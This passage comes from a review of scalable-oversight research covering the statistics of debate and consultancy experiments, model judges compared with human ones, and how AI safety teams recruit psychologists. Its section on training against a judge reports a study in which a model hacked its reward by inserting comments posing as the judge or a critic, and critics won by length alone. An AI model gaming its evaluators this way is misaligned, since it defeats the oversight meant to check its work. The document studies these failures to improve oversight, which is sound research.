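In the second table, consultancy corrected wrong answers at least as often as debate did, and debate's whole advantage came from judges who started with the right answer and kept it. This makes sense if many judges go along with whatever the consultant argues. An opponent seems to protect judges from being talked out of a correct answer, but nobody planned this comparison in advance, so the protective effect is a hypothesis for the next study to test. The data are public, and a proper model could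 also account for the topics and transcripts that judges shared.

### Scoring confidence

Accuracy gives the same credit to a judge who is 51% sure of the right answer as to one who is 99% sure. How exact ties are scored can also matter. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, an answer counted as right only if the person gave the correct option more than 50%, so an answer of "50:50" was scored as wrong. In the second study, a 50:50 answer got half credit. People are usually less sure before they get help, so the stricter rule can exaggerate the improvement. If one in ten of the first answers had been an exact tie, half credit would have raised the starting accuracy from 55% to 60%.

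Scoring rules such as the Brier score avoid the cut-off by using the stated probability itself. Suppose a judge gives 80% to one of two answers:

| Score | If that answer is right | If it is wrong | Saying 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, squared error on one answer | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Brier, summed over both answers | 0.08 | 1.28 | 0.50 |
| Logarithmic, log₂ of the probability given to the truth | −0.32 | −2.32 | −1 |

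As with the Brier scores, a logarithmic score closer to zero is better. Both rules reward judges for reporting their confidence honestly. A judge who is right 60% of the time averages 0.28 on the first Brier score by reporting 80% confidence, but 0.24 by reporting 60%.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most in how they treat extreme confidence. The penalty for being certain and wrong is 1 on the first Brier score but infinite on the logarithmic score, so researchers who use the logarithmic score have to keep people away from 0% and 100%. Log-odds are also infinite at 0% and 100%, and Recchia and colleagues changed any probability below 1% to 1% and any above 99% to 99%. Even with those limits, moving from 75% to 99% counts for about three times as much on the log-odds scale as moving from 50% to 75%, so a few people who often answer near the ends of the slider can dominate an average.

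Two versions of the Brier score are in use, so a paper should state which one it reports. The averages in Recchia and colleagues' first study, 0.329 without arguments and 0.376 with them, probably come from the version summed over both answers. On the other version, answering "50%" every time scores 0.25, so both groups would have done worse than that. This seems unlikely, because participants were right about 70% of the time and typically put around 80% on an answer that was right in three cases out of four. Halving the averages converts them to the other version and gives about 0.16 and 0.19, both clearly better than 0.25.

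The group without arguments had significantly better Brier scores (*p* = 0.006) despite slightly lower accuracy, because the model was usually right and they trusted it more.

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, which reports on a forecasting competition, explains that a Brier score has three components. *Uncertainty* is how unpredictable the outcomes are. *Resolution* is how well the forecaster gives higher probabilities to the cases that turn out true, and *calibration* is whether stated probabilities match how often things happen. For the judge who always claims 80% and is right 60% of the time, uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, resolution is zero, and the calibration error is (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04. Together they make the 0.28 above. Oversight depends heavily on resolution, because a supervisor needs to know which verdicts to double-check. If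 the same judge said "60%" every time, they would be perfectly calibrated but still wouldn't help the supervisor choose which verdicts to check.

### Correcting for many tests

If a method has no effect, a single test of it has a 5% chance of giving a significant result, and eight independent tests have a 34% chance of giving at least one. Recchia and colleagues made eight predictions in their first study but only three in their second, partly to reduce this risk.

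Carro and colleagues used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. If a corrected value is lower than the one before it, the correction raises it to match. For example, *p*-values of 0.010, 0.012 and 0.040 become 0.030, 0.030 and 0.040. This last step often produces ties, which is probably why debate, majority voting and weighted voting all have *p* = 0.028 in their paper.

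The debate result was much stronger before correction. Of the 23 people who changed their answer, 19 changed from wrong to right, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that lopsided only about three times in a thousand. The result also survived a strict correction, which counts in its favour. However, the three results with *p* = 0.028 aren't independent confirmations, because the voting groups reused many of the same judges.

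Researchers have to use judgement to decide which tests belong in the same family. Michael and colleagues found *p* = 0.04 when comparing human debate with human consultancy, and they also compared the two protocols with GPT-4 as the expert. If both comparisons were equally important, the corrected value is 0.08. If the human comparison was the main test, 0.04 needs no correction. Readers can only be sure which value applies if the researchers named the main test before they saw the data.

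Splitting the data creates extra tests that are easy to overlook. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, the research suggestions significantly lowered accuracy in the first wave of participants but not in the second (*p* = 0.54). By a rough calculation, the effects in the two waves don't differ significantly from each other, so there may be no real difference for the changes to pay and instructions to explain.

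### Reading a null result

A non-significant result can mean that a method has little effect or that the study was too small to tell. The confidence interval distinguishes these cases, unlike the *p*-value.

The result for the research suggestions is a good example of an informative null. The published figures imply that the interval for the suggestions' effect on accuracy runs from about three points worse to one point better. The team designed the study to detect an improvement of about eight points, and the data rule out an improvement that large for these 48 questions.

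Researchers can use an *equivalence test* to check whether an effect is small enough to ignore. Before collecting data, they choose the smallest effect that would matter, say four points. If the whole confidence interval for the effect lies between −4 and +4, they can conclude that any effect is too small to matter. Choosing the limit after seeing the data defeats the purpose, because a wide enough limit makes any result look equivalent.

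Carro and colleagues tested whether debate helps with a related question, but their null result is uninformative. The paper reports *p* = 1.0 for the comparison with guessing, which is not strong evidence of no effect because the value is that high only after correction for multiple tests. The uncorrected value would be about 0.14, which is consistent with a useful benefit as well as with no benefit.

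Small human baselines are also imprecise. For the ten people who researched Recchia and colleagues' questions without seeing an AI answer, the 95% interval around their average accuracy runs from about 64% to 82%. With an interval this wide, the comparison can't show whether seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy by several points or lowered it by several points. A paper that compares a model with "human performance" should therefore report the interval, the number of people, and how it chose them.

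Even a precise null result applies only to what the researchers tested. For example, the narrow interval for GPT-4's research suggestions is evidence only about suggestions of that mediocre quality. In the published version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues accept that their null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly".

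## Language models as stand-ins for human judges

Detecting a ten-point gap between debate and consultancy takes about 256 independent verdicts per condition. A team using a language model as the judge can collect thousands without recruiting, paying or debriefing anyone, which raises the question of whether the field still needs human experiments.

How a language model should judge depends on what it is for. A model that simulates a human judge should make the mistakes people make, while one that replaces the human judge in a real system should make as few mistakes as possible, and how people would have judged hardly matters.

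### The case for model judges

Researchers can clear a model judge's memory between sessions, so practice can't bias a comparison. Practice may have biased Rahman and colleagues' comparison of consultancy and debate, because all their judges did consultancy first. Researchers can also choose how much weaker the model judge is than the debaters.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for this kind of study. The experiment used 128 two-option questions from each of nine datasets, covering reading comprehension, mathematics, logic, images and other subjects. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants, and up to four models of different strengths acted as judges. The experiment took about five million model calls.

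Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but it did less well when compared with judges answering alone. When the debaters could quote an article hidden from the judge, debate helped all but the weakest judge, though reading the article helped more. When nothing was hidden, debate made the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, less accurate. It helped GPT-3.5 (*p* = 0.037), made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself, less accurate. Debate may therefore work best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but still able to follow them. Researchers would have to recruit several groups of known ability to look for this pattern in people.

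The team also looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges were about as easily convinced when that answer was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent was present, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps if nothing is hidden from the judge. One model, the proposer, answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A copy of the same model, the critic, decided whether the answer was right and explained why. A weaker model, the judge, then gave a verdict. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defended its answer and there was no critic.

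They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 70% of answers are right, a judge that accepts everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only about 41%. The last column below gives the share of correct verdicts for which the judge did some checking of its own.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Debate's gain in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
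|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the team's summary, describes a case in which the judge failed to check an objection. The critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong output for an input of zero. The judge wrote that the code treated zero as a special case, which it didn't, and accepted the program.

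Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Still, debate beat open consultancy here. Recchia and colleagues said no public test had shown any oversight method doing so with human judges and a frontier model. A human study could test for the same two conditions by measuring how accurate people are without the critic, how accurate the critic is, and how often people check its claims.

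### Training against a judge

Model judges are most useful for studying training, which needs far more verdicts than people can supply. Having eight people each judge 1,000 solutions, at ten minutes per solution, would take about 1,300 person-hours, and a training run goes through many such batches.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model's verdicts supply the reward. Reward hacking, which includes judge hacking, means earning that reward without doing the task well. The judge, a smaller model that stayed fixed, gave eight verdicts on each solution, and the share in favour became the reward. In the debate version, a critic argued against the solution and was rewarded with the share of verdicts against it, so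 a solution that won six of the eight verdicts earned 0.75 and its critic earned 0.25.

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The model learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic, and nearly all of its solutions contained them by 60% of the way through training. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the answer key. The two-point gain is small, but the stability is valuable because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

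The result depended on limiting critics to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, critics wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters.

The strongest argument for substituting models for human judges is that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next. If so, an experiment with a model judge tests the arrangement that would be used in practice, and the model's judgements don't need to resemble a human's. This argument applies only to the parts of the process that models take over.

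### How model judges compare with people

Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested people and models on the same kind of task, questions about a hidden story:

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Answering alone | 60% | 48% |
| After consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| After debate | 88% | 76% |

Debate added 28 points for both model and human judges, so an experiment with models alone would have estimated the human gain correctly. But it would have overestimated debate's lead over consultancy, which was 22 points for models and 10 for humans.

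Some of the human advantage comes from the study's design. The researchers trained 30 people and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their answers. Those 21 then practiced for five weeks, while the models worked from a prompt. The judge models were also early ones, and stronger models did better on the same debates, so the table is weak evidence about whether people or models judge better today.

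In the COVID-19 study, Rahman and colleagues gave model judges personas that imitated real participants. After debate, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for models without personas. Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign that such models could supervise advanced AI, but as stand-ins for human judges they were about eight points too accurate.

Carro and colleagues made the largest comparison. They used five commercial models and three small open ones as judges, with and without a prompt that assigned the judge a true or false general belief about the topic. For the commercial models, accuracy before and after debate was:

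| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 52% → 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% (*p* = 0.044) | 52% → 53% |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 54% → 61% (*p* = 0.022) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 50% → 60% (*p* < 0.001) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 53% → 54% |

People's accuracy had risen from about 48% to 59%. Much of the contrast with the models comes from the design.

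Models without an assigned belief had little room to improve, because they probably knew most of the answers from their training data. GPT-5.2 gained only about six points, but its errors fell by more than a third on net, whereas people's ten-point gain cut their errors by about a fifth. GPT-5.2 had the best result of the five models, however, so it isn't typical of them, and Claude Sonnet 4 seems to have got worse.

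Assigning beliefs left more room for improvement but made the results harder to interpret. Accuracy fell from 13% to 8% among Claude Sonnet 4 judges assigned a false belief, while it rose from 20% to 44% among people who actually held one. The prompt told the model to answer from the assigned perspective, but also to abandon it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. As Carro and colleagues acknowledge, a model that kept the false answer may have been following the first instruction rather than finding the debate unpersuasive.

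The small open models are better evidence of a real difference between judges. Without any assigned belief, all three became less accurate after debate. Gemma-3-4B, which had room to improve and had not been told to resist persuasion, fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that such models are too weak to evaluate a strong debater's arguments, which fits what Kenton and colleagues found with Gemma 7B in 2024.

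The number of model judgements can also be misleading. The roughly 75,000 judgements came from only eight models, which creates the same problem as having a few people each judge many debates. Copies of one model also share mistakes. Expanding panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies from three judges to seven didn't significantly improve accuracy. When three copies discussed a case, a judge who alone had the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. Panels of different models with different personas showed the opposite pattern, although in three-judge panels the reversal could be due to chance.

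### The people who remain

When language models replace human raters, researchers' own judgements and biases still affect the result. In an October 2025 talk, which Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Geoffrey Irving observed that machine-learning researchers are keen to automate human feedback but still spot-check the data and the models' outputs.

In the 2026 training experiment, for example, researchers noticed that the critic was winning through length alone, judged this a fault, and set a word limit. They also decided what to reward. They could measure the hacking because they had an answer key. Without one, someone would have had to notice it by reading solutions.

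Spot checks can easily miss a problem. If a model judge makes a particular systematic mistake in 1% of cases and a person audits 100 verdicts at random, the sample has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it. If the person recognises the mistake only 40% of the time, the chance of missing it rises to 67%. A debater that learns to exploit the mistake will make it more common and so easier to catch, but by then training will already have rewarded the debater for exploiting it.

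Irving's point is a good reason to keep studying people. But if models give most of the verdicts, researchers should focus less on how well a layperson judges one debate and more on how well an expert auditor finds rare errors in a large sample. Few experiments so far have tested such auditing.

### What each kind of judge can settle

Experiments with model judges can settle questions about those judges, such as whether a critic improves a particular model's verdicts or whether training against that model leads to hacking. They are also good for narrowing down designs before a human study. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that the number of rounds and the order of speaking made little difference to their model judges, so these are probably not the first things to test on people.

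A protocol that helps simulated judges during screening may not help human ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to simulate participants in behavioural research. In one comparison with 156 published studies, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

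Experiments with model judges can't measure how often people catch an error, when they get tired, or which tricks persuade them. People would probably be suspicious of a solution containing comments that pose as the judge, and unlike models, they can get bored halfway through. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, describe a protocol in which a person accepts a claim only after it passes a series of small checks. The protocol's guarantee depends on how reliably the person carries out each check. If a true claim has to pass ten checks and the person gets each right 95% of the time, it may survive only 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues tested the protocol with a model as the checker, and they say this doesn't estimate human reliability.

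### Checking a simulation against a small human study

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a model is an acceptable substitute for human raters on a particular task. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) extends it to crowdwork, where different people rate different items. It repeatedly draws several human ratings for each item, replaces one with the model's rating, and compares agreement with and without the replacement. By default, the model passes if disagreement rises by reliably less than 10%. For example, if Krippendorff's alpha is 0.60 among people, it has to stay above 0.56 with the model included.

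About 100 items are often enough. Across 201 combinations of model and dataset, models passed in 35%, or 47% with the best prompt for each. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one task is little evidence about another.

Agreement of this kind is also a limited standard for oversight. According to *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), some models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other when rating debate speeches, yet strong models tend to give lower scores. A model could agree with people on ordinary debates and still fall for different tricks once a debater trains against it. The test set should therefore include debates optimised to mislead.

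A small human study can also correct a large simulated one. Hullman and colleagues describe a method called prediction-powered inference, in which the model predicts the responses of the people in the study and of many simulated participants like them. For an average, the corrected estimate is

*H* + *λ*(*M*ₐₗₗ − *M*ₛₕₐᵣₑ𝒹)

Here *H* is the human average, *M*ₛₕₐᵣₑ𝒹 is the model's average prediction for the cases people also judged, and *M*ₐₗₗ is its average for the large simulated sample. Suppose 200 people are right in 60% of debates. The model predicts 70% for those cases and 74% for 10,000 others, which suggests the people happened to get slightly harder cases. The estimate is 64% with *λ* = 1 and 62% with *λ* = 0.5. The data determine *λ*, which shrinks towards zero when the model predicts people poorly.

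This works even if the model's predictions are inaccurate, because the people's answers correct them. But the two sets of cases must come from the same population, and the human sample must be large enough to estimate the model's error. A comparison of protocols also needs people in every condition. In Khan and colleagues' study, models were 12 points less accurate than people after debate and 24 points less accurate after consultancy, so a correction based on debate alone would have underestimated people's accuracy after consultancy by 12 points.

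Simulated responses have so far only slightly reduced the number of human responses needed. In one study that Hullman and colleagues cite, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was equivalent to adding at most 1,275 human decisions. A very large simulated sample multiplies the effective size of the human sample by about 1/(1 − *ρ*²), where *ρ* is the correlation between the model's predictions and people's actual responses. Doubling the effective sample size requires a correlation of about 0.7, and the gain in that study implies a correlation of roughly 0.35.

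If participants secretly copy their answers from a chatbot, the model will appear to predict human judgments very well, but the researchers will have calibrated it against another language model rather than against people.

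## How teams have acquired these skills

Teams that use language models as judges still have to check them against people, so they need someone who can run a human study. Evidence about how teams found that person is patchy. Job adverts show what employers wanted but not whether they hired anyone, and people with relevant degrees may now do other work. For example, Felix Binder's profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme, describes a background in cognitive science and a job on Meta's alignment team, where the research is about the psychology of models. First-hand accounts of running experiments on people are better evidence, but they are rare.

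### OpenAI's call and what followed

In February 2019, alongside the paper *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, OpenAI announced that it was hiring social scientists to work full time on experiments with people. It wanted experience in human cognition, behaviour and ethics, and in designing rigorous experiments. It considered psychology, economics, political science and law relevant, and said the experiments would not require a background in machine learning.

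In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell wrote that they couldn't rule out needing tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short interactions, with many social scientists to help get good judgements from those people. Research studies have stayed far smaller. Shi and colleagues, for example, collected 35,613 judgements.

OpenAI ran its physics debates with people later that year, but after the team dropped its statistical comparisons, the work used little of the experimental skill OpenAI had advertised for. It is unclear from the call whether anyone joined because of it. Irving moved to DeepMind and then to AISI, and both organisations later recruited cognitive scientists.

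### DeepMind's advert and one applicant's interviews

In 2022, DeepMind advertised for a research scientist in cognitive science on its Scalable Alignment Team. The person would design and lead experiments with people alone or with people and AI systems. DeepMind wanted candidates with a record of research in cognitive science and added, "No experience with machine learning is required".

Vael Gates, a computational cognitive scientist, heard a different account from someone who applied to DeepMind for this kind of work. In the early stages, interviewers asked about neural networks and set coding and algorithm problems, but asked nothing about research on human subjects. This is a secondhand account of one person's experience, and later interviews may have covered experiments. But a company that puts every applicant through its usual technical screen first will lose some of the people it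 wanted the advert to attract.

### Gates's case that few such jobs exist

Gates told this story in 2022 while arguing more broadly that people had misread the title of Irving and Askell's paper. The term "social scientists" includes anthropologists, sociologists and economists at every level, but according to Gates, the job suited roughly PhD-level quantitative cognitive scientists or neuroscientists who had run experiments on people, programmed regularly, knew some machine learning and sometimes published in computer science. Gates estimated that perhaps zero to two such jobs opened each year, that they were very competitive, and that an economist with a master's degree and no programming experience would find none.

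Gates fitted the profile well, having run an experiment with thousands of participants and collaborated with computer scientists at Berkeley. OpenAI and Ought had been hiring around 2019, but in 2022 Gates found only one job, at DeepMind.

Gates also didn't expect to enjoy the work, because copying an AI protocol as closely as possible with human stand-ins does little to explain how people think, which is what had drawn Gates to psychology. Gates encouraged social scientists who could do technical or theoretical safety research to do it directly. A few others could survey or interview AI researchers, work that employed perhaps five to twenty people. Gates suggested that the rest consider policy, operations, support roles such as coaching, or building the AI safety community.

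The objection Gates liked best was that the number of vacancies doesn't measure the need for social scientists, since the field might need a hundred good ones even if nobody is paying for them. Irving and Askell wrote about what the research needed, while Gates was advising people who had to find a job, so both views could be right.

### Hiring since 2022

Google DeepMind offers the clearest example of hiring a specialist who then ran the experiments. In the conference talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024) describes running experiments on AI help for human fact-checkers as a research scientist on the company's safety team. Bridgers has a psychology PhD from Stanford and did postdoctoral research on how people cooperate, according to *Sophie Bridgers*, a profile from MIT's Early Childhood Cognition Lab. Bridgers had also studied how people exploit loopholes, as when a child told to clear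 the floor piles every toy on the bed.

In the talk, Bridgers warned that a rise in average accuracy can hide harm in the cases where the assistant is wrong, and described separating those cases from the rest. The published experiments later reported results this way. Researchers don't learn this habit from benchmark work, because a benchmark has no person who might trust the model too much. The post by Bridgers and colleagues credits a team of six with equal contributions.

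AISI's Alignment Team includes Konstantinos Voudouris, who completed a psychology PhD at Cambridge in 2024. The notice for his February 2026 talk calls him "the cognitive scientist" on the team, which suggests there was only one. His colleagues come from quite different fields. Marshall, for example, has a PhD in quantum computing and uses complexity theory to work on debate. Voudouris's talk on juries is evidence that a psychologist contributes to the theory of debate, but not that the team has run a human debate experiment.

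AISI also has a senior psychologist, Christopher Summerfield, who is a research director there and a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford. He is responsible for societal impacts rather than scalable oversight, but he co-wrote *AI alignment is a human problem*.

These cases fit Gates's estimate. Two specialists, Bridgers and Voudouris, are known to have taken jobs in scalable oversight over about four and a half years. Employers don't announce most of their hires, so the true number is probably higher, but it would have to be more than nine to average over two a year.

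Hiring for related work has been broader. Before its name changed in 2025, AISI (then the AI Safety Institute) sought a *Research Scientist for Behavioural Science and AI Research* to lead studies of how AI affects its users. Candidates needed experience leading experiments on people, collecting data online, handling research ethics and data protection, and working with large language models.

UK AISI's *Research Assistant*, a more junior post with a deadline of 1 June 2026, was on a team that studies persuasion, manipulation and emotional attachment to chatbots. The requirements were close to Gates's profile:

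- experience of planning and running human experiments
- strong coding in Python or R
- strong knowledge of multilevel statistical models
- knowledge of how developers train and evaluate frontier models

But AISI required only a bachelor's degree, so at least some of this work is open to people without a PhD. The six-month contract was long enough to run an online study but probably too short to run a second one that corrected the first one's mistakes.

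Psychologists can also join an AI company to work on something other than oversight. Google DeepMind's *Senior Psychologist or Sociologist* post called for research experience in areas such as child development, attachment and online safety. The company's Amplified Oversight team (its term for scalable oversight) also takes students. According to LMU Munich's *Timo Kaufmann at Google DeepMind as a Student Researcher* (2026), a PhD student joined the team in June for six months, though a placement there need not involve experiments on people.

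Overall, Gates seems to have been right about the number of oversight jobs and the need to program. The demand for people who can run human experiments is larger than the number of oversight jobs, but much of it is for studying how AI influences its users.

### Collaboration

Irving and Askell admitted that their "lack of experience outside of ML" kept them from specifying all the experiments they needed, so they had to find out what to ask for before they could hire anyone. Several OpenAI researchers helped organise a workshop at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, led by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Margaret Levi and Federica Carugati, and the group was still meeting regularly when the paper came out. Irving and Askell also consulted Philip Tetlock, whose forecasting research had found that some amateurs predict world events better than many professionals. They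 proposed a similar search for "superjudges", people with an unusual talent for judging debates, which training and teamwork could improve.

These conversations produced good questions, including whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another. But an acknowledgement shows only that a conversation took place. A collaboration needs someone with the time and budget to collect data, which a professor who gives advice for an afternoon doesn't have.

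Carro and colleagues' study is a better example of a collaboration that got as far as running an experiment with participants. Its power calculation, ethics approval and analysis of chat rooms as groups suggest that the team had the necessary skills, although the author list doesn't show who supplied which. The team did most of this well but left out something important, a direct test of debate against consultancy.

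Joint appointments may work better than occasional meetings. Summerfield has posts at both Oxford and AISI. Sydney Levine, a psychologist at New York University, is also a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, according to a UK AISI fund's list of expert advisers. Someone with two such posts can learn what an AI company needs while keeping access to a university's ethics board and students.

Psychologists can hire technical help too. In *Probing whether RLHF takes LLMs further from human goals*, a proposal on the research funding website Manifund, three specialists in judgement and decision making asked for $14,000 to pay for an engineer's time and computing. They wanted to test whether training on human feedback makes language models copy human biases. The proposal doesn't prove that they ran the study. The amount they requested is less than a sixth of what Recchia and colleagues paid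 the freelancers in their second study.

### Specialist groups and learning by doing

A specialist group keeps its experience from one study to the next. Ought was already running experiments with people when Irving and Askell wrote their paper, and they cited the group as a model. Modulo Research, the group behind Recchia and colleagues' studies, is the best recent example. For its second study, the team made fewer predictions and planned for the statistical problems it had met in the first. The team could also reuse what it had learned about finding experts in surgery and Lojban, because its collection of flawed answers covered many of the same subjects.

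Despite this experience, the second study's analysis made the harm from GPT-4's research suggestions look more certain than it was. A small group has few colleagues to catch such errors, and it may have to change direction when a grant ends.

The team at New York University learned mostly by debating and judging alongside the students they had hired. This gave them a detailed understanding of why judges went wrong, but it took nearly a year, and they used silent judges even though Irving and Askell had already reported that this caused trouble. An experimental psychologist would probably also have objected to starting the consultancies months after the debates.

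Open Philanthropy also funded Samuel Bowman's research at New York University on improving human feedback. A list of grants can't show whether any of that money paid for the debates.

### Funding people who already have the skills

UK AISI has tried to bring in outside researchers without employing them. In 2025, its Alignment Team published an agenda and asked in it to hear from cognitive scientists and "People who could run human experiments". Irving explained the thinking in a talk that October, summarised in *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. He argued that researchers are motivated by well-posed problems, so a young field that wants their help should write down its problems in the language of their discipline.

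The Alignment Project, an international fund that AISI launched in July 2025, has a cognitive science agenda that does this. In its part on human error, AISI treats supervision as a problem of mechanism design, the study of how to set rules so that people's separate choices lead to a good result. The questions would be familiar to a psychologist:

- Should training give less weight to a rater's unsure answers, or to raters whose confidence is poorly calibrated?
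- Do raters spend their time well? In theory, they should decide quickly on both very easy and very hard cases, because extra thought changes little in either.
- Which questions should a rater ask a model to find out whether its answer is right?
- People can partly judge an expert's trustworthiness from tone and crispness. Do AI systems give off any similar signal?

None of these requires training a large model. Carro and colleagues' results on weighted votes and group discussion are already relevant to some of the agenda's other questions.

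The part on running oversight protocols with people is more specialised. AISI wants someone to test whether cross-examination helps in human debates, since Michael and colleagues didn't use it. It also wants a human test of prover-estimator debate, a newer protocol designed to avoid obfuscated arguments. Finally, AISI asks whether a small change in what people see can drastically change a protocol's outcome, and it knew of no earlier work on this. A psychologist could design that test, but would need help understanding which small changes matter to the theory.

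The fund moved quickly for a public body. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applications opened on 30 July 2025 and closed six weeks later. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their plans with a research sponsor, which gives a newcomer some of the background that a colleague at an AI company would provide. The UK government announced the awards on 20 February 2026, nearly seven months after the launch, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

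UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applicants competed for 60 grants. With £27 million available, the average grant would be about £450,000, enough for several studies the size of Recchia and colleagues' second study. AISI lists cognitive science among the funded fields, but its three featured projects are about a safer design for AI systems, the economics of incentives, and the algorithms used in training. The list of fields doesn't show how much money went to experiments on people.

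The payment terms may also discourage such experiments. The fund pays monthly in arrears as projects reach milestones, but participants expect to be paid within days. A university can cover the gap more easily than a small research group. The fund is also too unpredictable to plan a career around. UK AISI expected to open a second round in summer 2026, but by August a notice in its *The Alignment Project* said that a similar programme was unlikely that year, although other academic grants would follow.

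Recruitment also takes place at conferences. Voudouris and colleagues proposed a half-day workshop on AI alignment for the 2026 meeting of the Cognitive Science Society, and called it "a call to arms". They planned six research talks, three of them at least partly about how weaker agents can supervise stronger ones, and half an hour for small groups to work out which experiments to run. The closing session would cover funding from AISI. Seven years after Irving and Askell's paper, the organisers still thought cognitive science had played only a limited role in how companies develop frontier AI. We can't tell from the proposal how many people attended the workshop or changed their research afterwards.

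Funders can also pay for someone to retrain. Open Philanthropy gave £29,700 to Brian Christian, who had commented on a draft of Irving and Askell's paper, towards a psychology doctorate at Oxford on human preferences. This is cheap, but a doctorate usually takes at least three years. Language models took less time than that to go from debating poorly to writing both sides of the debates in most new studies.

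### Comparing the routes

Each row below rests on only one or a few cases, so the entries are rough.

| Route | Speed | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring a specialist | Months to recruit, then often a year or more to a published study | A salary: £65,000–75,000 a year for AISI's research assistant | Interviews that select for coding, or one specialist with nobody to check their designs |
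| Collaboration | Quick to start, slow to produce data | Mostly staff time | Good conversations that never lead to an experiment |
| Specialist group | Faster after its first study | A grant or contract | The experience stays outside the AI company, or disappears when funding ends |
| Learning by doing | Nearly a year at New York University | Researchers' time and participants' wages | Repeating mistakes that others have already made |
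| Grants to outsiders | About seven months before the research starts | £50,000 to £1 million per project | Money goes to other fields, or the next round doesn't happen |
| Retraining | Three years or more | £29,700 towards one doctorate | The questions change before the person is ready |

Hiring looks best for an organisation that plans a series of studies. Ideally it would hire two people, so that they can criticise each other's work. AISI's research assistant would cost about £38,000 to £43,000 for six months, including the employer's pension contribution. That is much less than Recchia and colleagues paid the participants in their second study.

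A team that plans only one study needs a few days of an experimentalist's time before it collects any data, but it probably doesn't need to hire one. The worst problems in the COVID-19 and New York University studies came from the order of the sessions, and random assignment would have prevented them with almost no extra work.

### What each side has to learn

A psychologist who joins this research mainly has to learn how model training uses human judgements. Most psychology experiments measure an average effect, but in scalable oversight a rare mistake by a human judge can matter more than the average, because training can teach a model to exploit it.

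Psychologists may also have to give up the habit of trying not to change their participants. Most social science tries to describe people as they are, but oversight research is closer to engineering, so a team can train judges who need it and stop using those who still judge badly. The team then has to show that its method works for judges selected and trained this way, rather than for the public.

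The practical knowledge is easier to acquire. A psychologist needs to know that small changes to a prompt can change a model's answers, that companies may replace a model during a study, and that a model may have learned the answers to the test questions in training. They should measure how well the model does alone before they recruit anyone. They also need enough programming to generate the material and record every exchange. Someone who already analyses data in Python or R could probably learn this in a few months. They don't need to know how to train a large model. DeepMind didn't ask for this in 2022, and in 2026 AISI listed experience of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as desirable but not essential.

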